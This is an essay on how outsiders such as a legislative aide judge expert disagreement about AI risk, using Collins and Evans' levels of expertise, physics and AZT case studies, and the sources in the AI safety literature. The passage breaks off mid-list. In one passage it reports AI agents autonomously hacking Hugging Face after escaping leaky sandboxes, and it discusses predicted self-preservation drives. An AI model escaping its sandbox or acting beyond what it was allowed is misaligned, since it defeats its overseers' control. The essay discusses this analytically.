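# How non-specialists judge expert disagreement about AI risk from published literature

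## The dispute about AI risk and the people who judge it from outside

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, and most of the people who must act on the answer do not work on AI. For example, a legislator's aide might have one day before a committee takes up an AI bill to find out from a stack of papers and press cuttings whether the experts think the danger is real. Several of the papers are preprints, made public before peer review. She reads carefully but knows none of the authors. People who take part in a field's research community are insiders. The aide is an outsider, or non-specialist, because she judges the field's claims without taking part. Sociologists and philosophers have written a good deal about how outsiders judge claims in physics or medicine, but much less about how they judge claims about AI.

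Her instruction combines three judgements. The first is certainty, or how strongly the evidence supports a claim, regardless of who believes it. The second is agreement, or how many of the relevant experts accept the claim. The third is seriousness, or which work those experts read, argue with and build on.

An outsider can misjudge how certain a scientific result is, how far experts agree, or how serious a dispute is, and can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has spent decades among physicists, said in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that scientific work looks more decisively right or wrong from a distance, so outsiders can be surer than insiders. A reporter who misjudges agreement may give two sides equal space when expert support for them is very unequal, which is called false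 balance. Someone who misjudges seriousness may mistake an old quarrel for a live dispute, meaning one that the relevant researchers still treat as unsettled and worth working on. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, recommends that policymakers start with seriousness, by asking whether the disagreement they see matches the uncertainty among the experts.

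Experts can divide over an idea that is central to one group's work and unfamiliar to many others. One example comes from AI safety (research that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, though people dispute its boundaries). "Instrumental convergence" is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, including self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. It is unproven, and no single experiment could settle it because it concerns "sufficiently advanced" systems without specifying how advanced. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers and engineers in which about half agreed with a version of the prediction. Yet 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, which implies that some accepted the prediction without knowing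 the argument for it. Safety researchers, by Field's account, broadly accept it as basic. Only 111 people answered the survey, a tenth of those Field wrote to, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts disagree about how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe, how soon systems powerful enough to cause one will arrive, and whether present methods can keep such systems under control. Much of the dispute concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

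Estimates of likelihood span almost the entire possible range. Field, drawing on earlier sources, puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99 percent and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at effectively zero. LeCun still held this view when he gave Fortune an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports from the interview that extinction does not worry him at all and that he worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies bend the rules to keep smaller competitors out. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds the opposing position. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French account of the dispute, presents Amodei as the advocate of precaution and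 strict regulation, and LeCun objects that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman say in public that AI could kill humanity.

Non-specialists cannot settle the dispute by comparing credentials. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Field counts the other two among those who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation.

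On timing, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper in September 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) replied that nobody need worry about that particular scenario. But he also holds that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real, and he thinks the talk of doom has made matters worse. A non-specialist who sorted experts into "worried" and "not worried" could not place him in either group. LeCun's reasons are different. He expects "world models", systems that learn about the physical world, to displace the language models on which the industry now relies, so he thinks the present pace of progress in language models is little guide to when anything dangerous might arrive.

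Whether people can control such systems became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the platform Hugging Face on their own. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, also reports LeCun's explanation that the sandboxes, sealed environments that should keep a program away from everything outside them, leaked. LeCun says the agents did what their operators had asked and competent engineers could have prevented the incident. This clearly reflects the outlook that Field labels "AI as controllable tool". People with the rival outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control by themselves. The incident alone cannot show which outlook is right, because people with the second outlook could accept every fact in LeCun's account and still draw the opposite lesson, since a system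 that finds the holes in its sandbox is just what worries them.

### Levels of knowledge

How much of this the aide can judge depends on what kind of knowledge she has. Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans set out a scale of these kinds in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), and the scale has become a standard reference for the problem.

The lowest level of the scale is beer-mat knowledge, the kind that helps someone win a pub quiz but does not equip them to act. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the scale, gives the example of a person who knows how the bishop moves but is not a chess player. In the AI dispute, an example is the headline that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. The aide can repeat the headline, but it may not be quite accurate. In De Agostini's version, LeCun said "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI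 agents and "not at all" about extinction.

Popular understanding comes from serious journalism and popular books, and it includes the reasons for experts' views. An aide who has read the interview as well as the headline knows that LeCun is calm because he blames bad engineering. The reading notes restrict this level of understanding to settled science, which makes sense because a simplified account of an unsettled question is liable to leave out one side of the dispute as well as detail.

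Primary source knowledge is what a person can learn by reading a field's papers without contact with its researchers. By mid-afternoon, the aide might have this kind of knowledge about instrumental convergence. She has read Field's survey and the papers behind it, and she can define the term, reconstruct the argument and list some objections. But she cannot tell whether safety researchers still argue about those objections or stopped years ago. In other fields, intelligent readers have made serious mistakes because they didn't know this kind of thing.

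Collins and Evans draw a line across their scale at this point. The kinds of knowledge below it come from reading and the ordinary competence that people acquire by growing up in a society, while those above it require tacit knowledge, which members of a community use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Collins calls the division a gulf in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, an introduction to later work in this tradition, quotes the pair's view that the three lower kinds of knowledge might be said "hardly to enter the category of specialist expertise at all". In the Physics Today interview, Collins said that knowing which published work to take seriously and which to ignore is one of the things that only members of the community pick up. If he is right, the aide's stack of papers helps her least in judging which work to take seriously.

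Interactional expertise comes above the line. It is fluency in a field's spoken language, gained through long contact with its researchers, without the ability to do the research. Collins acquired it among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) illustrates it with an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the largest of the detector projects. Barish said that a forty-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the four-kilometre machines needed only their extra length to reach the planned sensitivity. Collins interrupts the transcript here to invite readers to work out how to respond. He had asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", an arrangement of the light that the big machines would need, and it had not. He then asked whether some noise could depend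 on that arrangement. Barish said that of course it could, though he thought dealing with it was a matter of dull technical work and nothing fundamental.

By Collins's standard, a reader who followed every step but could not have asked that question has less expertise than a clear explanation makes them feel they have. LeCun's argument about leaky sandboxes is easy to follow, but the aide can test herself by trying to work out what someone who tests AI agents for a living would ask him next. A reporter who had spent years talking with such people might know, and Collins and Evans include high-level journalists among those who can reach this level of expertise. But the aide has only until tomorrow, whereas Collins had been immersed in the field for nearly a decade when he passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind test.

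Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's research, such as designing a sandbox or devising an experiment to find out whether a model will try to escape from one. This expertise is narrow. Building language models is a different skill from forecasting humanity's future, which may be a skill that no one has yet. Coxon spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and Marcus, who defends him against people who belittle his career, says that Coxon is in a position to speak to some of his claims but not others.

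Not everyone accepts the line Collins and Evans draw, or the importance they attach to it. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* complains that the blind test excluded mathematics, which a working gravitational-wave physicist told him was central to the job, and that the conclusions generalise from a single case study, however thorough. He would rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another specialty than by a sociologist who can talk like an insider. That seems right for judging how certain a finding is. A statistician who has never met an AI researcher could explain to the aide within minutes how a ten percent response rate affects a survey. But the statistician could not tell the aide which preprints safety researchers are arguing about this month, so the reviewer's objection does not change where the line falls for that judgement.

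The aide does have one skill of her own, which Collins and Evans call meta-expertise, the ability to judge other people's expertise. Everyone has some of it, and can assess an expert's manner or notice when the expert's remarks are inconsistent. Collins warns that it is unreliable in anyone without local knowledge of the people concerned.

### Insiders of which community?

*Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins 2018) defines an expert as someone whom a specialist group has socialised, and deliberately leaves out whether the group is right. On this view, astrology is a specialty just as astronomy is, and two experts can disagree fiercely without either being less of an expert. Asking an insider would therefore tell the aide what the insider's community takes seriously, but would not settle whether that community deserves to be taken seriously.

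Several communities claim authority over AI risk, whereas with gravitational waves it was fairly clear which community to ask. Field sorted his respondents into safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Safety researchers firmly rejected the idea that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, while the other two groups answered nearer the middle of the scale. Safety researchers also knew the concepts of AI safety far better than the others did, but knew some standard concepts of machine learning slightly worse. Each side can therefore say, with some justification, that the other lacks relevant knowledge. However, fewer than one in ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme, so their answers may not represent safety researchers in general. Field's three groups also leave out security engineers, professional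 forecasters, and scholars who study the harm AI does now, such as wrongly refusing people loans.

Which of these communities matters depends on how the problem is described. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, call the set of specialisms that bear on a decision "target expertise", and they point out that the set changes with the description of the dispute. Their example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached their pastures. Government scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive half-lives, soils and vegetation, and under that description the farmers had no relevant expertise. If the scientists had described it as the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have been among the experts.

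The quarrel over the Hugging Face attack has the same structure. If the problem was insecure sandboxes, the aide should ask security engineers, and LeCun does say that several AI laboratories understand security too poorly. If the problem was what the agents were inclined to do, she should ask safety researchers. If the greater danger is regulatory capture, neither group is especially qualified to judge, and she should ask an economist. Collins and colleagues would have researchers from the target field choose the specialisms, with help from social scientists who know how science works. That is sensible advice for a government setting up a commission, but it helps the aide less because she would have to know which field was the target before she could ask anyone in it.

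## Why papers alone do not show which disputes are live

The aide wants to know which disputes in her stack of papers are live, but this is hard to tell because specialists often reject a claim by ignoring it. Nobody publishes a refutation, so the paper stays in the literature and looks much like any other. Collins tried to show this with a small study of physicists, and then he and two colleagues tried a computer test. Weinel traced what happened when a head of state judged a medical dispute from papers he had found online. All of this evidence comes from physics and medicine.

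### A paper that ten specialists would not read

Late in 2010, the physicist John Clapham (a pseudonym) sent Collins a paper he had recently published in *Progress in Physics*. LIGO and similar interferometers send laser light down two long arms and look for the tiny changes in length that a passing gravitational wave should cause. Clapham argued that these detectors could never work because their light travels through a vacuum, and the effect would appear only in a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass. If he was right, an international project costing about a billion dollars could never have succeeded.

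Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, and the paper looked to Collins like serious physics in every way. A specialist in gravitational waves agreed that it was "professionally done". Collins emailed it to a dozen people in the field and asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it as usual. He told them he wanted to know only what they did with such papers, not whether the argument was valid. Ten replied, most of them senior. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of the author, and none had heard of the paper. None would study it further, though two said they would ask someone else's opinion. Collins later published the study in a journal as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins 2014).

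From the replies, he compiled eight cues that specialists use to reject a paper like this one. The right-hand column is based on his assessment of what an outsider could do with each cue, with some additions.

| Cue | Could an outsider use it? |
|---|---|
| Training has directed specialists' attention to other work | No |
| The style feels wrong in ways that are hard to write down | No |
| The specialist has never heard of the journal | No, without knowing which journals specialists read |
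| The specialist has never heard of the author | No, for the same reason |
| The specialist has never come across this paper or similar ones by the author | No, for the same reason |
| The author has achieved little in science | Barely: an outsider can find a list of publications but not judge what it amounts to |
| The author and the journal mostly cite themselves and a small circle | Partly: an outsider can count citations but has no threshold |
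| The paper attacks relativity, and that dispute is long over | Only with some knowledge of the field's history |

Collins tested the cues on himself, reasoning that if he could not use one after his years among these physicists, someone with less experience probably could not either. He could not use the first six. He had also never heard of the journal, the author or the paper, but he could conclude nothing from this because he did not know which ones a physicist ought to have heard of.

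Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist has heard of nine in ten of the people who do serious work in his field and one in ten of those on its fringe. He is nine times as likely not to recognise a fringe author as a serious one, so an unfamiliar name multiplies the odds that the author is on the fringe by nine. An aide who has heard of nobody in either group finds every name unfamiliar, so an unfamiliar name does not change the odds for her.

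Cit patterns are easier for outsiders to use because anyone can count citations, but the counts can mislead. Four of the ten specialists mentioned how often Clapham cited himself and how little he cited the wider literature. But one of them pointed out that Collins cited himself at about the same rate. Collins had an innocent reason, since he had studied the same group of physicists since 1972, but an outsider could not have learned that from counting citations.

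An outsider might get further with the last cue than Collins allows, since she can learn from any textbook that relativity has survived many tests. But she would still have to recognise that a paper about light in a vacuum was an attack on relativity. One senior theorist said he had ignored such papers since the mid-1990s. Collins thinks this shows unusual patience, because most physicists had stopped reading them decades earlier.

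A diligent search might not have made up for all this. Clapham had posted more than fifty papers on arXiv, the server where physicists put their preprints, and the latest forty were all in its "general physics" category, which physicists know carries little weight. *Progress in Physics* had also printed a declaration in 2006 accusing the major journals of censorship. The aide could find both facts in an afternoon without being sure what either meant. A very experienced physicist from another field, who read a draft of the study, searched for Clapham's name and found "no obvious red flags".

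Collins had only ten replies, but he says he was not averaging opinions. He argues that each member of a close-knit field can speak for a shared way of judging, and that he could hear the common tone after the first couple of replies. This is a fair defence of the narrow finding, since ten refusals out of ten leave little doubt about how this field would receive this paper. It does not show how specialists treat unorthodox papers in general, because Collins tried only one, and an attack on relativity in an obscure journal is an easy case.

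### How a rejected claim survives in print

Joseph Weber founded the search for gravitational waves, but by about 1975 nearly all his colleagues had stopped believing his claims to have found them. In 1996 he and a co-author, B. Radak, reported that pulses in his detectors coincided with bursts of gamma rays from space. If correct, the result would have deserved a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s, he found no one who had read the paper.

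Physicists had once paid attention to Weber. When he proposed a new theory of why his detectors were so sensitive, neutrino scientists considered it seriously before rejecting it, which Collins calls giving it a run for its money. Collins says an idea rejected in this way has passed its "sell-by date", even though nobody has refuted it beyond all doubt and its supporters can always find grounds to continue.

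Even when experts publish a refutation, the timing can depend on politics. Weinel (2010), in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, describes Weber's claim that his cheap metal bars were more sensitive than the expensive interferometers others wanted to build. Colleagues dismissed the claim at conferences for years. They published a rebuttal only in the early 1990s, almost ten years after he first made the claim, because he was using it to lobby politicians against funding LIGO. A legislator's aide who checked the literature before then would have found a published claim by the founder of the field but no published answer.

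### Four papers and a filter

Perhaps a better reader than the aide could spot such papers from the text. Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2017) tested this in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* with the software that arXiv uses to screen submissions. Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, ran the test. The software compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities. It also checks how the author uses the most common words, which is another sign of whether the author belongs to one of those communities. Human moderators check the papers it flags, and arXiv generally posts the rest without review.

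In the year from July 2014, moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions. The filter had flagged 88 percent of the rejected papers it could process, and 91 percent of the papers that moderators moved to general physics. The moderators rely on cues much like those Clapham's readers use. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, interviewed five moderators, who described looking for familiar names, standard topics and appropriate references. They seldom read a paper in full.

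Collins and Reyes-Galindo each chose two papers that were technically competent but that they knew specialists did not take seriously:

- Weber's 1996 paper. The filter did not flag it.
- A 1989 paper by Aglietta and others, who reported that gravitational-wave detectors in Rome and Maryland had registered signals at roughly the time when neutrinos arrived from an exploding star. By the accepted theory, the star would have had to turn 2,400 times the mass of the sun into energy. The filter found nothing fringe about the paper, though a moderator would have had to decide which category it belonged in.
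- A 2015 paper by Mostepanenko about the Casimir effect, a faint attraction between surfaces that are extremely close together. It revived a ten-year quarrel about how precisely anyone could measure the force. Collins and colleagues give no separate filter result for this one, but arXiv had posted it in a regular category.
- A 1978 paper by Beyer on the pressure that sound waves exert. The filter would have accepted it as normal.

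The last paper had already misled physicists. Reyes-Galindo and his co-authors had cited it in an article of their own, with the approval of a senior colleague who had published in acoustics. A referee warned them that it came from a "silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might restart the quarrel. They replaced the reference, and the journal accepted the article within three days.

The filter would have caught Clapham's paper, so it did better than the physicist who searched for his name. It missed only papers whose authors wrote like insiders, as one would expect of software that measures whether a paper resembles a community's work. The test shows that such papers exist, but four hand-picked examples cannot show how common they are. Two of the four are also debatable, because the verdict on Beyer rests on a single referee and a group of physicists still thought highly of Mostepanenko's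 work. The Casimir quarrel had never been resolved, but by about 2011 younger researchers had moved on to other questions.

Citation counts did not separate the papers any better. By August 2015, Google Scholar listed eight citations of Weber's paper, including three by Collins in discussions of how everyone had ignored it. It listed 93 citations of Beyer's paper, which had accumulated at a steady rate. An outsider would reasonably have concluded that Beyer's paper was in good standing.

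### Mbeki and the AZT papers

Physicists harmed no one outside their field by ignoring Weber, but a South African president's misreading of a medical dispute helped delay treatment during an AIDS epidemic.

AZT is a drug that stops HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, from copying itself. People with HIV took it for years to hold off illness, and pregnant women took a short course to avoid passing the virus to their babies. Scientists did argue about the long-term use. *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT* (de Saille, 2017) describes the early trials, in which high doses damaged some patients' bone marrow so badly that they needed transfusions. A later three-year trial, Concorde, followed 1,749 people who had early symptoms or none, and found that AZT made no statistical difference to the progress of the disease.

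By 1999 there was hardly any such argument about the short course of AZT. Four placebo-controlled trials had found only one toxic effect that was more common in babies exposed to the drug, a mild anaemia that cleared up within twelve weeks. Another study followed 234 uninfected children from the first of these trials, about half of them exposed to AZT, for up to 5.6 years and found no harm. That October, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed out that nobody could yet know what might happen after twenty or thirty years. The specialists agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, which is a weaker claim than saying the drug was harmless.

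On 28 October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki told the upper house of parliament that a large volume of scientific literature described AZT as a danger to health. He urged members to read it on the internet so that everyone could start from the same information. Weinel has tried to reconstruct what Mbeki had read. Weinel's reconstruction includes a newspaper exchange between a doctor and Anthony Brink, a barrister who considered AZT too toxic to count as a medicine. It also includes a dossier of papers by Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist at Berkeley who denied that HIV causes AIDS. A few days before the speech Mbeki probably received a long review by a group of dissenters from Perth, Australia, who argued that AZT was useless and poisonous. The full list is unknown. Mbeki later recalled working through the literature with dictionaries around him and phoning the health minister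 when he did not know a word.

One defender of the Perth group's review of AZT called it "a very lengthy article with millions of references" in a very senior journal, and pointed out that the dissenters included Nobel Prize winners. Michael Cherry, a zoologist who wrote for *Nature*, knew no pharmacology but had written scientific reviews himself. He searched for articles on AZT, found 6,472, and saw that the Perth group had left out almost everything from the previous five years. He had also never heard of the journal, which, given his experience, suggested that it was not a senior one. Citation counts support this, since other journals cited it 1,148 times in 2004, compared with 159,498 times for the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

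Weinel calls this kind of knowledge "domain-specific discrimination". People who spend time in a research community learn about its journals, personalities and old quarrels along with its science. Experts therefore use social cues, as Mbeki did, but they have better ones. Weinel also notes that distance from the research usually makes people more certain than the specialists, whereas it made Mbeki less certain.

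The case, often told as proof that reading papers cannot replace contact with experts, is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears. Some of the trouble was bad reading. Weinel looked up four papers that Brink particularly relied on and found that their authors supported giving AZT to pregnant women. Brink had quoted one team's warning about a possible cancer risk but left out the next sentence, where anyone with the full paper could have read the team's view that the need to prevent infection outweighed the risk.

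The government had been refusing to supply AZT to pregnant women since October 1998, and Weinel thinks Mbeki began reading about the drug no earlier than March 1999. The papers therefore cannot have caused the original refusal, but they gave Mbeki a scientific reason for it. The ruling party had objected to the expense, and de Saille adds that Mbeki wanted to free South Africa from dependence on foreign donors. Before the speech, he had asked a group of South African scientists about the Duesberg dossier, but the contact ended quickly when they criticised it.

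Estimates of the deaths that followed depend on what people count. Collins and colleagues repeat a figure of 10,000 avoidable deaths linked to Mbeki's advice to parliament. De Saille cites an estimate, which Mbeki and others dispute, that the lack of adequate treatment in general caused about 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

### Weinel's test for a live dispute

Weinel proposes four criteria for deciding whether an apparent scientific controversy is genuine. He applies only two to AZT and tries the others on different cases, but all four can be applied to the Perth review.

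The criterion of *explicit argument* requires that experts actually be arguing with one another, so contradictory papers are not enough. Weinel suggests checking whether both sides are still publishing, because the losing side's output drops once a dispute is settled. He searched for peer-reviewed papers concluding that the risks of the short course outweighed its benefits, starting with Brink's reading list. He found only the Perth review, which dealt mainly with long-term use and relied largely on work from before 1994. He then checked the positions of bodies that assess drugs. The FDA and South Africa's regulator had licensed the short course, and the World Health Organization and the US treatment guidelines endorsed it. All four positions were reviewed against the evidence around the time of the speech and none changed, so by this criterion the dispute was not live.

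The people making the claim must have relevant expertise, which Weinel measures by their contact with the research community, not by their titles. Mbeki clearly fails this test, but the dissenters are a harder case. Seth Kalichman, a psychologist who has studied them, says none of their experts ever did research on AIDS, but Weinel concedes that a few people who know the field well say the cause of AIDS is still in dispute.

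To meet the criterion of *constitutive work*, a claim must rest on some recognised scientific activity, such as experiment, systematic observation or theory. Weinel's example of failure is Andrew Wakefield, who told a press conference in 1998 that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. He and his co-authors had stated in their paper on twelve children that they had not proved an association. The Perth review would probably pass, though its argument may be bad, because it used a published laboratory experiment to argue that AZT could not reach an effective level in the body. A toxicologist, David Back, replied that the experimenters had never meant to model the body.

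To pass the test of continuity with science, the people making the claim must intend to keep as much of existing science as their findings allow. Intelligent design fails because it explains living things by a supernatural designer, a cause that nobody can test. Weinel thinks the AIDS dissenters pass because they mostly used ordinary methods and at first tried to publish in ordinary journals.

The judgment therefore depends almost entirely on the first criterion, which is a problem for the claim that papers cannot show which disputes are live. Weinel interviewed scientists, but the decisive evidence came from a literature search and regulators' public decisions, both of which the aide could collect. Weinel says that in principle anyone can apply the criteria. Reading papers one at a time misled Mbeki, but surveying the whole literature on a narrow question would have served him well.

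The method has limits. AZT was a favourable case because doctors had run trials on one well-defined use of one drug, and regulators were legally required to reach a verdict. Publication can also decline because people lose interest before a dispute is settled, as happened with the Casimir quarrel.

### Does this defer too much to insiders?

Collins and Evans conclude from cases like these that governments should follow the consensus of the relevant experts on strictly technical questions. Governments may still decide against what the experts would prefer, but they must give their political reasons openly. On this view, Mbeki was entitled to refuse AZT because of its cost or to avoid dependence on Western companies, but not to present that refusal as a scientific judgement.

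The rule provoked strong opposition within science studies. Weinel reports that influential scholars called it technocratic and anti-democratic. He also reports that when he arrived in Cardiff as a doctoral student, Collins warned him that the research programme might not survive. Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, two of the leading critics, object that deciding which questions count as technical is already political. Wynne had done the research on the Cumbrian sheep farmers whose knowledge government scientists overlooked.

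Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996), a study of AIDS activists in the United States, describes how people without scientific qualifications made real contributions to research on treatments. Patients knew things that the published results did not reveal. De Saille, citing Epstein, mentions that participants in drug trials often hid the other medicines they were taking and swapped doses so that everyone had some chance of getting the real drug. A reader of the trial report would not have known this, and an insider who talked only to other researchers might not have either.

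Collins accepts that the farmers and the activists had something to contribute on technical questions. He objects to calling them "lay experts" because he thinks they were simply experts who had learned from experience. He draws the boundary between people who have been immersed in a subject and people who have only read about it, whatever their qualifications. He thinks people without qualifications can rarely contribute to a technical question, though reading journals easily gives them the impression that they can. He admits that the exceptions need more study. Collins and Evans have since resisted attempts to loosen the boundary, and they worry that people will claim "interactional expertise" to justify joining technical debates without first showing that they have it.

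This answers Epstein better than it answers Jasanoff and Wynne. Under the rule, a government should listen to the farmers once they count as experts, but it could not have used the rule to learn in advance that sheep farming was relevant. Weinel concedes more than his teachers do. He thinks experts are the best judges of whether a dispute is live but should not be the only ones, because a close community can suffer from groupthink and someone close to it may know something its members do not. His example is the stockbroker of a scientist who promotes cold fusion. If the scientist has been buying shares that would profit from his claim, the broker knows something relevant to how far to believe him.

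Insiders can be wrong about what they ignore. Clapham's readers knew this, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. LIGO detected gravitational waves in September 2015, so they lost nothing by ignoring him, but in 2010 they had not shown that he was mistaken, and they did not claim to have. Collins argues that policy can proceed anyway. If Clapham had to choose a policy without knowing whether he would be himself or one of his opponents, he would surely agree that one paper with this reception was no reason to redirect a billion-dollar project.

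That argument is persuasive when the neglected paper proposes a discovery, but weaker when it gives a warning, because wrongly ignoring a warning may be far worse than looking into it. After Mbeki's speech, South Africa's drug regulator sensibly reviewed the safety of AZT again, although it had no previous notice of the problem he described and few specialists believed his claim.

### What would have to be true of AI risk

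Collins's result carries over to AI risk only if there is a recognised community of experts whose neglect of a paper is informative. He could rely on ten replies because gravitational-wave physicists share a language and a reading list. AI risk has several such communities, and a paper that one discusses every week may be unknown in another. Many respondents in Field's survey did not know about instrumental convergence, perhaps only because they work in a different part of the field. Treating neglect by experts as a reason to dismiss work, as in Clapham's case, would have given them grounds to ignore the idea.

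The community also needs a way to settle its disputes. Physicists could set aside attacks on relativity because of a long record of experiments, and doctors could compare babies who had received AZT with babies who had not. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether advanced AI will cause human extinction. An argument about it may disappear from the journals because someone answered it, or because the people who cared about it got tired of repeating it.

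The aide could still copy Collins's method on a small scale by sending one of the preprints she has to a few specialists and asking whether they would read it. If they all work in the same community and their replies agree, she will learn whether that community takes the preprint seriously. She would have to send it to specialists in a second community before she could say anything about "the experts".

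## What the written record on AI risk contains and leaves out

The documents in the aide's stack look similar, but some needed approval from anonymous reviewers and others only from their own authors. She is likely to find six kinds of document.

| Document | Who checks it before publication | What a reader can infer from its form |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | A few researchers whom the journal or conference chooses | Someone outside the team found the work acceptable, which doesn't mean the field agrees with it |
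| Preprint | Software and moderators, who mainly check that it belongs on the server | Very little about its quality |
| Forum post | Moderators, if the author is new; other readers respond afterwards | What one community is discussing, often with objections underneath |
| System card, a company's account of a new model and its tests | Mainly the company's own staff | What the company is willing to report; silence about a test is not a good result |
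| Institute report | Reviewers whom the institute chooses, if it has any | Who had a chance to object, if the institute names its reviewers |
| Open letter | The organisers and the people who sign | The signatories accept the wording, or enough of it to sign, for reasons they may not share |

Peer review guarantees less in computing than the aide may suppose. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication *Transformer*, describes how overworked academics increasingly hand their unpaid reviewing to ChatGPT. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, condemns the practice in its rules. Review is also slow by the field's standards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months. Good researchers therefore rely on preprints, and an aide who ignored every preprint would miss much of the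 best recent work.

Forums have their own checks. Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a discussion site for people who want to improve their reasoning. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the site discusses AI risk, explains that moderators read every newcomer's first contribution and readers vote posts up or down. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, is for work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. New members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and the moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. A post there is better evidence than a preprint that the work is serious, but it reflects the judgment of only one community.

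The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discloses more about its reviewers than most institute reports do. It lists about thirty civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society, and eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the reviewers therefore make the systems whose safety is in question. The aide cannot tell from the list which objections the writers accepted.

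### How one community produces its documents

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study the epistemic culture of AI safety, meaning the shared habits by which a community produces and judges knowledge. Ahmed says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, that they started by using the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, to find out who was doing AI safety work. They then examined the community's career advice, reading lists and forums, and in a separate study they interviewed people who work on alignment. This method can show how a community operates, but not what share of all safety research comes from it.

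Ahmed's group argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one. A central part of it is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Members call expanding the community "field-building", according to a notice of a later talk by Ahmed (UC Santa Cruz, 2025). Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists the four channels that Ahmed's group describes.

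Many people enter AI safety through online community-building. The careers site 80,000 Hours lists jobs by cause and ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed remembers the site describing AI safety as neglected, and thinks the money that has since arrived makes that out of date. The second channel is forecasting, in which members estimate when very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Ahmed wonders what people who expect it within three to five years will say if it hasn't arrived by then. The third channel is research papers. Members post many of these directly to forums without peer review, and others quickly build on them.

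The record also includes essays written for prize competitions. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was. It received 135 essays. It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for writing up a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy had not funded. Paying people to challenge its assumptions suggests that the funder was open to outside criticism, although it set the question and ran the contest itself.

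Ahmed is a critic of the community. She calls the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and says institutions fell for hype, though she found most of her interviewees "very earnest" and thinks some of their technical work is valuable. Her description of the four channels could be accurate even if she is wrong about the danger, because how a belief spread does not determine whether it is true. Later critics have used the study to make a larger claim than Ahmed's group did. The group wrote that the community's claims were gaining influence, but Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study when it says that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

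Members of the community give more practical explanations for their publishing habits. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tend to give him three reasons for avoiding the usual venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, adds that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write.

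This account is consistent with Ahmed's description of people who work fast, in a small circle, and often skip the journals. So if the aide can't find an argument in the journals, that is poor evidence that experts rejected it, because its author may never have submitted it.

### Three maps of the field

Researchers who count papers have to decide what belongs in the field before they can describe it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain:

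- a term for AI or machine learning
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete"

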